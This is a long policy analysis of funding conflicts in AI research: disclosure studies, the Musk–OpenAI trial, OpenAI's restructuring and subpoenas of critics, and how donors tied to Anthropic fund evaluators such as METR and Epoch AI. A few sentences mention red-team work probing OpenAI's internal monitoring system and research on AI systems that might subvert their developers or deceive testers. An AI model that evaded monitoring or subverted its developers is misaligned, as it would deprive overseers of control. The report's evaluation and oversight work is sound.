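*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a September investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN could acknowledge these without admitting that they changed the panel's conclusions, and the panel could reasonably reply that its members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for donors. But governments could have better judged whether the conflicts affected the conclusions if the panel had published its members' interests with its first report.

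The allegation also concerns a type of tie that ordinary disclosure handles badly. A researcher funded by a foundation whose founder owns shares in an AI company can comply fully with NeurIPS's rule by naming the foundation, and most readers will not know about the shares. For example, a reader who sees that Coefficient Giving paid for a study may not know about Good Ventures' financial interest in Anthropic. A better form would ask authors to state any interests they know their funder has. Bak-Coleman and colleagues partly deal with this in their own declaration, which covers the companies' "related philanthropic organizations" as well as the companies themselves.

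### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Medicine has the most evidence, because its journals have required disclosure for decades. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, which combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. Company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Bosten and Kleinberg also cite a study of randomised trials by Rosa Ahn and colleagues, in which lead investigators had financial ties to the drug's maker in 76% of the trials with positive results and 49% of those with negative results.

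Neither comparison proves that money biased the results, since companies may sponsor trials of the drugs most likely to work and hire the investigators best at running them. But both show that the association persisted long after disclosure became routine. The clearest benefit of disclosure in medicine may be that it let researchers measure the association.

Readers respond to disclosures, but not very precisely. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the stated funder. The doctors trusted company-funded trials less and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. However, they marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones. Good studies therefore lose credibility they deserve, which gives honest researchers a reason to say less about funding.

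Disclosures may not affect how peer reviewers rate papers. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed authors' conflict-of-interest declarations to some reviewers at an emergency medicine journal but not to others. The two groups rated the papers almost identically. If reviewers of AI papers behave the same way, NeurIPS would gain little by showing them the funding lists before acceptance.

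Even a complete declaration doesn't show readers what to look for in a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) compare the statistical tests in different studies of Meta's platforms, where Meta's role was public. In a Meta study of benefits to users' well-being, a result counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. The 2020 election research, which looked for possible harm, used a stricter standard. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have passed the test used in the well-being study.

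The correction was sound practice, since a study that tests many outcomes will find some effects by chance. The problem is that the two standards differed, which a reader could notice only by comparing the methods. A declaration also comes with a published paper, so it can't reveal studies that a company kept to itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no research published by Facebook on measures it had tried that failed or made things worse.

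Disclosure can even make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely gave each student a suggestion. The students earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the student was accurate, but others earned more when the student guessed high.

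| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Rewarded for high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewarded for high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

When the students knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the students still guessed higher than they would have without the warning. The students were also less accurate and earned less, while the advisers earned more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the students to discount what they said, or because they felt that a warning gave them permission to be biased.

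The experiment is more like an expert advising a minister than a scientist publishing a paper. The students had only a single number to rely on, whereas other researchers can examine a paper's methods and repeat its tests. A scientist who exaggerates in a paper to make up for readers' distrust is therefore much more likely to be caught than someone who gives private advice or writes a short policy article with sixteen colleagues.

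In a later study, published in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice as a result. This is a strong argument for disclosure where people have a real choice, as a professor does when a company offers a consulting fee. The argument is weaker for a laboratory that can't study a company's model without the company's help.

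Some institutions do more than collect declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare the UN panel with three of them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee that reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have public declarations, a standing review committee and rules on when members must step aside. They also want governments to pay into a common pool, so that no one can match a donor to a particular piece of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has written its own conflict policy.

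Members of the European Union's scientific panel on AI may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one, and they must declare other interests, including those of close relatives. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued that even this panel could not rely on managing conflicts of interest. It warned that AI companies had spent years building influence in universities and think tanks, and that these companies could challenge the panel's decisions in court if its members were not impartial.

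A complete ban on ties would exclude nearly all of the authors in the social media sample who publish most often in leading journals. It would also put people who declare everything at a disadvantage, because those who did not disclose a grant would still qualify. A less restrictive option is for editors to make sure that at least one reviewer of a paper with declared ties has no ties.

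## Legal rights of donors and the rules that limit them

Once a donor completes a gift to an American charity, the charity owns the money and its board decides how to spend it. The directors owe duties to the charity, not to its donors. They must make decisions with care, put the charity's interests before their own and keep to its stated purpose. If someone gives an AI laboratory $1 million without conditions and then dislikes one of its studies, the donor can't demand the money back but can refuse to give more. A donor's influence therefore comes mostly from the prospect of future gifts.

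A restricted gift gives the donor a more lasting influence. A university that accepts $1 million for research on AI and disability can't move the money to a general AI centre when its priorities change. Under a model law that almost every state has adopted, the university needs the donor's consent to change the restriction, or a court's permission if, for example, the original purpose has become impractical. The restriction can also protect researchers, because a dean who loses interest in the subject can't spend the money on something else.

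Traditionally, only a state's attorney general, acting for the public, could sue a charity for misusing a gift. This rule spares charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors. But attorneys general have few staff for overseeing charities, and some states let donors sue as well. In 1997, Connecticut's Supreme Court refused to let a foundation sue the University of Bridgeport, which had closed the nursing school whose students the foundation's gift supported. The foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms.

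California law is more favorable to donors. In 2005 a court there let a donor sue over a professorship that UCLA had allegedly not filled with a qualified person. The federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on that case in a January 2026 ruling, when she considered whether Elon Musk could sue OpenAI over his donations (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

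### Musk's donations to OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They said it would not exist to enrich anyone and would try to make its technology open source, so that anyone could use and adapt it. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. Lovely points out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that there was no written gift agreement.

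By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors could provide. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. In September Musk told the others in writing to either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay".

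Altman responded to the pressure the next day by saying that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar message. In November, however, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed course three months later "then it was a lie". Musk ended his quarterly donations and left the board in February 2018, but kept paying the rent until September 2020.

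In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, in total about 340 times what Musk had donated. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that its staff could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

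### The claim and the defence

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He argued that he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose, on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source. If so, his gifts may have created a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use the money for that purpose.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI.

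Under the principles that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. For example, a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even if the hospital would have done the research anyway. By the same reasoning, Musk could have made it a condition of his gifts that OpenAI remain the nonprofit it already was, but he had no document that clearly set that condition.

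OpenAI (2025) also argued that Musk could not sue because he had not made the cash donations himself. Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds. In such a fund, the sponsor legally owns the money and the donor recommends which charities should receive it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument because Musk had recommended the gifts and the sponsors had followed his advice. A ruling for OpenAI on this point could have prevented many other philanthropists from enforcing the terms of their gifts.

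In March 2025 the judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, calling the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block it if Musk could prove there was a trust, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 she found enough evidence on both sides to hold a trial.

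The case had become much smaller by the time the trial began in April. Musk had originally made 26 claims, of which four remained against OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2026). He dropped the two fraud claims days before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He also asked the court to direct any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from its board. OpenAI objected that he was changing the case at the last minute.

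### What the 2026 trial decided

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The trust claim had a three-year limit, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. Musk said he did not discover its full extent until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the profit caps.

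OpenAI had strong evidence against Musk. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But there is no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as "untimely", according to Fortune (2026). The dismissal and her earlier rulings left the questions about donor rights as follows.

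| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Can a donor sue to enforce a charitable trust under California law? | Yes, Gonzalez Rogers ruled |
| Does a donor lose that right by giving through a donor-advised fund? | Not in Musk's circumstances, she ruled |
| Did Musk's donations create a charitable trust? | Undecided |
| If so, did OpenAI break its terms? | Undecided |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |

The first two answers favour donors, but they come from a single trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow her. Donors can strengthen their position by putting the purpose of a gift in writing and objecting quickly if the charity abandons it.

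The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. William Savitt, for OpenAI, called it "a substantive one", while Steven Molo, for Musk, called the time limit a technical defence, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that jurors also never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business.

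Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. No ruling on an appeal is publicly known. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle to win, since appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that her July order could let his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft proceed, but those claims concern competition rather than donors' rights.

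### The board's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already learned that investors and employees could limit it more effectively than a past donor could. In 2023 the board legally controlled the for-profit subsidiary, and no investor could outvote it. On 17 November four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but five days later they had agreed to take him back.

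Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

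The directors could have refused to give way, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff. The nonprofit could not have continued the research without that staff, because it had moved its own employees and technology to the subsidiary in 2019. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board when he returned.

The board lost partly because of money, but also because the directors gave employees very little explanation and many employees were loyal to Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. If the directors had explained themselves better, they might have kept more of the staff on their side, but OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power while Microsoft was trying to hire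 its employees.

### The attorneys general and the OpenAI Foundation

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI mainly operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, were in a much stronger position than Musk. This was because their job includes overseeing charities' assets, and they did not need to prove that OpenAI had promised them anything. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit, but both offices examined the restructuring themselves.

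In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a structure that would end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October they agreed not to oppose a revised version, which turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The main conditions were:

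- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but can't be a member. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off the company's board.
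- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The Foundation also received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. New investment has since reduced its stake to 22.5%, but its power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of that stake.

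These protections are stronger than those the nonprofit had in 2023, partly because the attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments. But the Foundation's wealth gives it a conflict of interest. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. If stopping an unsafe model reduced that value by 2%, the Foundation would lose $4.5 billion that it could have given away. All but one of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The conditions also don't stop employees or investors from threatening to leave, as they did in 2023.

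According to the University of Western Australia article, Musk's case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. The attorneys general did better, but they negotiated in private, and donors and the public could not vote on the terms.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

During the lawsuit, OpenAI demanded information about the funding of nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the company had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven of them. The recipients included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

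Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its opponents. Encode had filed a brief against the restructuring in Musk's case, and Kwon said it was reasonable to ask who was behind such interventions. Musk had given money years earlier to the Future of Life Institute, one of the other recipients. If he had secretly paid for a campaign against his competitor, the public would have had good reason to want to know.

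Encode and The Midas Project said Musk did not fund them, and objected that OpenAI had asked for much more than information about his funding. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that the subpoena covered an AI safety bill Encode supported. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He also said being subpoenaed had made it harder for the group to buy insurance.

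OpenAI's reason justifies a narrow question about Musk's money, but it is much harder to see why the company needed to know which journalists a small nonprofit had spoken to. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even a nonprofit with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to answer, and its donors may worry that their names will become public. In 2021 the Supreme Court took that worry seriously and struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general. The decision limits governments, not companies in a lawsuit, but anyone who receives a subpoena can ask a court to narrow it.

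A nonprofit that already publishes its funders has less to fear from questions about them. It could still keep the names of small donors private, since nobody would expect someone who gave $50 to control its research.

### Safeguards that institutions can adopt

Donors and attorneys general can enforce the terms of a gift, but they can rarely protect a researcher from pressure by a dean who is worried about losing the next gift. Institutions themselves can reduce the risk of such pressure in several ways.

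A gift-acceptance committee, such as the one MIT set up after the Epstein affair, reviews the donor and the terms before the institution takes the money. Such a committee could have questioned Facebook's reported say over the director of the Munich institute. Reviews take staff time, and the institution loses some gifts. The committee can fail if its members work for the president who wants the money, or if administrators split a large gift into amounts too small for it to review. There is little evidence that such committees work. Oxford had one in 2019 when it accepted £150 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, partly to house an institute for AI ethics, and academics still protested. The committee may have improved the terms or rejected worse gifts, but outsiders would not know.

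Academic control clauses block formal control by donors by leaving hiring, research topics and publication to the institution. Their main drawback is that some donors will go elsewhere. Old agreements that George Mason University in Virginia released in 2018 show why the clauses matter. The agreements had given donors a role in choosing or assessing some professors, and the university's president acknowledged that they fell short of its standards for academic independence. But a clause protects the institution rather than any particular researcher. Harvard closed Joan Donovan's project even though one of her donors had agreed to such a clause. That donor might have protected her better by reserving a right to move the money to another university, as the donor in the UCLA case had.

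A cap on one funder's share of the budget limits the damage if that funder leaves, but the organisation may have to turn down money it could use well. American tax law already encourages charities to find several donors, because those without broad public support face the stricter rules for private foundations. Under the usual test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public, and one private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support.

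Suppose a nonprofit raises $10 million over five years, $8 million of it from one foundation and the rest from small donors. Only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support, which brings the total to $2.2 million, or 22%. The nonprofit fails the usual test, though it might pass a looser one. Money from other public charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds, generally counts in full, so a wealthy donor who gives through such a fund can help the nonprofit pass without making it less dependent on large donors. Lightcone's survival after it lost two major funders suggests that having several donors helps, but it is only one case.

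An endowment protects an organisation from a funder who threatens not to renew a grant, but it is expensive. If an endowment pays out 4.5% a year, a nonprofit with a $2 million budget needs about $44 million to live on the income. An endowed organisation is also harder to close if its work is poor. Institutions with endowments still care about donors. Harvard had more than $50 billion when it accepted the $500 million pledge from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. An endowment can also create a new conflict of interest if it consists mainly of shares in a company that the institution studies or oversees, as the OpenAI Foundation's does.

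Pooled funds collect money from several funders and let someone else choose the projects, so that no funder can reward a particular researcher. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a good example. The US government and the motor industry have funded it in roughly equal shares since 1980, and an independent board runs it. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two major studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The reanalysis largely confirmed the original results, which industry groups had challenged.

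Pooling the money is not enough on its own. The tobacco companies jointly funded their research council, but tobacco lawyers chose many of its projects. Funders who give up that choice can no longer make sure that anyone studies the problems they care about, so some will contribute less. Funders can also still leave the pool if they dislike its findings.

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision. It is the most direct protection against an official favouring a donor or friend, and it would have been appropriate in the Donovan dispute. It costs little money but can exclude the person who knows the subject best. Subordinates may also guess what their recused boss wants.

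Recusal can fail when people have to enforce it on themselves, as it did with the journal editors who handled papers by their own recent co-authors. It also requires someone without the conflict to take over. In October 2025, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so if they had stepped aside from a decision about the company, only one director would have been left to make it.

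## Safety evaluators funded by people with stakes in AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of the company it oversees, but organisations that own no AI shares can face a similar conflict. A third-party evaluator, an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, needs donors who worry about AI. Many of the people who worry most and have the most to give became wealthy by investing in AI companies or working for them.

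### How company shares become grants

Anthropic has had ties to funders of AI safety research since it began. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. All three fund AI safety research, Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz through Good Ventures and Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences. Each already had a fortune from another technology company, so their grants did not necessarily come from Anthropic shares.

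Much more may come from people inside the company. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion in total, based on a company valuation of $380 billion and a *Forbes* estimate that each founder owned about 1.8%. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. If the founders still owned 1.8% each, their pledges would have been worth $177 billion at the higher value and $101 billion at the lower one. The true figures are probably somewhat smaller, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own.

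A founder may promise shares one year, move them to a donor-advised fund the next and recommend a grant to a safety organisation years later, and the organisation can't spend any of the money until after that last step. Dozens of Anthropic employees, and perhaps hundreds, have probably signed a public, non-binding pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company will match them. Some gifts may already have resulted from a sale in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

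| Source | Shares held or pledged | Money given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their wealth, or roughly $100 billion in late November 2026 | No known public total |
| Anthropic's employees | Shares worth billions, by Amodei's account | No known public total |
| Good Ventures | Anthropic shares, allegedly worth more than $7.7 billion | Largest source of Coefficient Giving's grants, which included $351 million for AI safety in 2025 |
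| Jaan Tallinn | Invested in Anthropic in 2021, current holding unclear | Main donor behind a fund that gave about $35 million in 2025 |

The Good Ventures figure comes from Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, who alleged in a post on X that the foundation's holding grew from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio (Bass, 2026). The increase is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the same growth would put the company's value at about $950 billion. But this only shows that Bass's two figures are consistent with each other. Outsiders should eventually be able to check them, because private foundations have to list their investments in public tax returns, which usually appear a year or more late.

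### The argument that these donors weaken scrutiny

Critics rarely set out the whole argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Some donors to evaluators have a financial interest in an AI company.
2. The evaluators would struggle without those donors.
3. An evaluator's findings can affect what the company is worth.
4. Evaluators therefore soften their findings, or donors favour evaluators who are unlikely to hurt the company.

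The first premise is true of Good Ventures, and the third is plausible. If Good Ventures owns $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, a report that lowered their price by 1% would cost it $77 million. That is more than METR, the best-known evaluator, raised in commitments in six months, which was about $71 million according to its *Updates*.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the evaluator. Bass says METR is financially dependent on Anthropic's success because Good Ventures is the main funder of METR's whole field. METR's website names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters. It does list the Audacious Project (a funding initiative run from TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR says it has many other supporters, and it gives no amounts. Open Philanthropy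 did recommend about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of. Bass's claim therefore looks exaggerated, though at least two of the supporters METR names, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are linked to people who invested in Anthropic in 2021.

Epoch AI is far more exposed. It lists donations of $70,000 or more and gives amounts for nearly all of them. The disclosed amounts since 2022 total about $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is lower, because Epoch also earns money from companies and governments. Still, if Anthropic's shares collapsed and Good Ventures had to cut its grants, Epoch would have good reason to worry.

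The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI. Transformer reports that she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is consistent with this claim about selection, but Coefficient Giving might also have refused because it thought a pause was bad policy, or that public protest would alienate the officials it hopes to persuade. One could test the claim by looking at how it treats equally confrontational campaigns against companies in which Good Ventures has no stake. If it turns those down too, the shares probably aren't the reason.

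Bass's version is harder to test because it makes opposite predictions. The post claims that METR cannot risk damaging Anthropic, and that organisations with the same funders also spread alarm about AI because alarm creates demand for their work. The theory could therefore explain a reassuring METR report as protecting Anthropic and a frightening one as creating demand for METR's own work. Anyone using this theory to judge an evaluator should say in advance what a compromised report would leave out.

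### The replies

Defenders of the funders can point out that once shares belong to a private foundation, American law forbids the foundation from passing the profits back to its founder. If Anthropic's valuation fell, Good Ventures would have less to give away, but Moskovitz would not personally lose the value of the foundation's shares. This weakens the suspicion of greed more than the suspicion of institutional interest, because people who run a foundation generally want it to have more money for the causes they believe in.

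Money may also matter less than shared beliefs. Transformer points out that many people at the organisations that monitor Anthropic see the world much as its employees do. A donor may have bought the shares because he thought a careful company should be at the front of the field. Selling them would remove the conflict of interest but wouldn't change that belief.

Evaluators also have few other sources of funding. They need researchers whom AI companies would like to hire, and METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI laboratories. The donors most willing to pay for this tend to be people who took AI seriously early, and some of them invested in it for the same reason. Evaluators that refused all such money would be more independent but smaller, and a company might overwhelm them more easily. This is a reasonable defence of accepting the money, though METR's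 support from Pew and Packard suggests that evaluators who look for other donors can find them.

In the statement that Transformer quotes, Coefficient Giving describes its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures but does not answer Elmore. Its public appeal for new funders to correct its blind spots is some evidence against the idea that it protects Anthropic, since new funders might support the company's critics. But the appeal required little sacrifice and does not commit Coefficient Giving to funding any of those critics itself.

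Many people in AI safety criticise Anthropic. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Transformer published Elmore's accusation even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But nobody has measured whether organisations that depend on Good Ventures criticise Anthropic less than others do.

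### Who accepts what

| Organisation | Published rule on money from AI companies or their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies and no gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment from AI companies and asks whether it will keep full editorial independence |
| Apollo Research | Charges the companies it evaluates a market rate and refuses other grants or investments from them |
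| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI | No published policy on gifts from these employees, as of March 2026 |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes almost the opposite approach to METR's. It argues that evaluators should be paid for their work, as they are in older industries. It will not accept a fee that depends on the result, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. A contract lets everyone see who is paying and for what. But an evaluator that relies on fees for income wants to be hired again, even if no single fee depends on a good result.

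Transformer's comparison does not cover Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that might try to subvert their developers, or the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Redwood works in the same field as METR, and in 2026 one employee from each spent three weeks working together to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring system, where they found new weaknesses. AI Now has different donors. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round* lists a $2 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation, which is not closely tied to any AI company.

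A rule against donors with any stake in AI would exclude almost every large foundation, because an ordinary diversified endowment contains shares in Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It would also cause problems for Epoch, which invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks and says the gains would help it most when its work matters most. A workable rule would need a threshold. For instance, an evaluator might treat a donor as having a conflict of interest if shares in the company under review made up more than 5% of the donor's assets.

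### METR's stricter rule and what it leaves out

METR used to accept some gifts from AI companies' employees. In 2025 it did not accept them from senior decision-makers, and it required such gifts to make up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It said that in practice it had usually been stricter and had declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". METR's *Why donate?* now says that METR cannot accept any gifts from employees of frontier AI companies.

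The old limit would have offered little protection once employees of the companies METR assesses became rich. With $71 million from other donors, METR could have accepted almost as much from those employees and still kept their share under half.

As METR's website summarises it, the new rule covers employees, so it does not stop an outside investor such as Tallinn from giving. It also may not cover employees' gifts through pooled funds. METR receives money from the funds of Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expects to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gives to such a fund and its advisers choose to support METR, the employee has not directed the gift. METR could ask the funds to keep employees' money separate.

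METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models for free. This in-kind support makes AI companies funders of METR in the broad sense, although METR correctly says that it has taken no money from them. METR could use donors' money to buy tokens for public models, but it needs the company's cooperation to run an unreleased model, however much money it has.

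The same person can have ties to a funder, an evaluator and an AI company. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was later an unpaid advisor to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He is no longer affiliated with METR and now works at Anthropic, where he led the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. The new policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers.

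In the published summary of its conflict policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. Its disclosures have been quite candid. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties to a company's employees would not be allowed to audit it, because auditors normally may not have lived with or dated the people they audit. That standard is demanding for a field in which a few hundred people have the necessary skills, but METR could apply it to the handful of staff on each assessment.

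### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. If its donors' interests led METR to soften its work, these reviews would be the place to look for evidence.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It said the survey was too small and its questions too crude, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It then wrote a second review of the corrections Anthropic planned to make. METR published both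 reviews and recommended the first, which let readers see what Anthropic had got wrong.

The next dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the research was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

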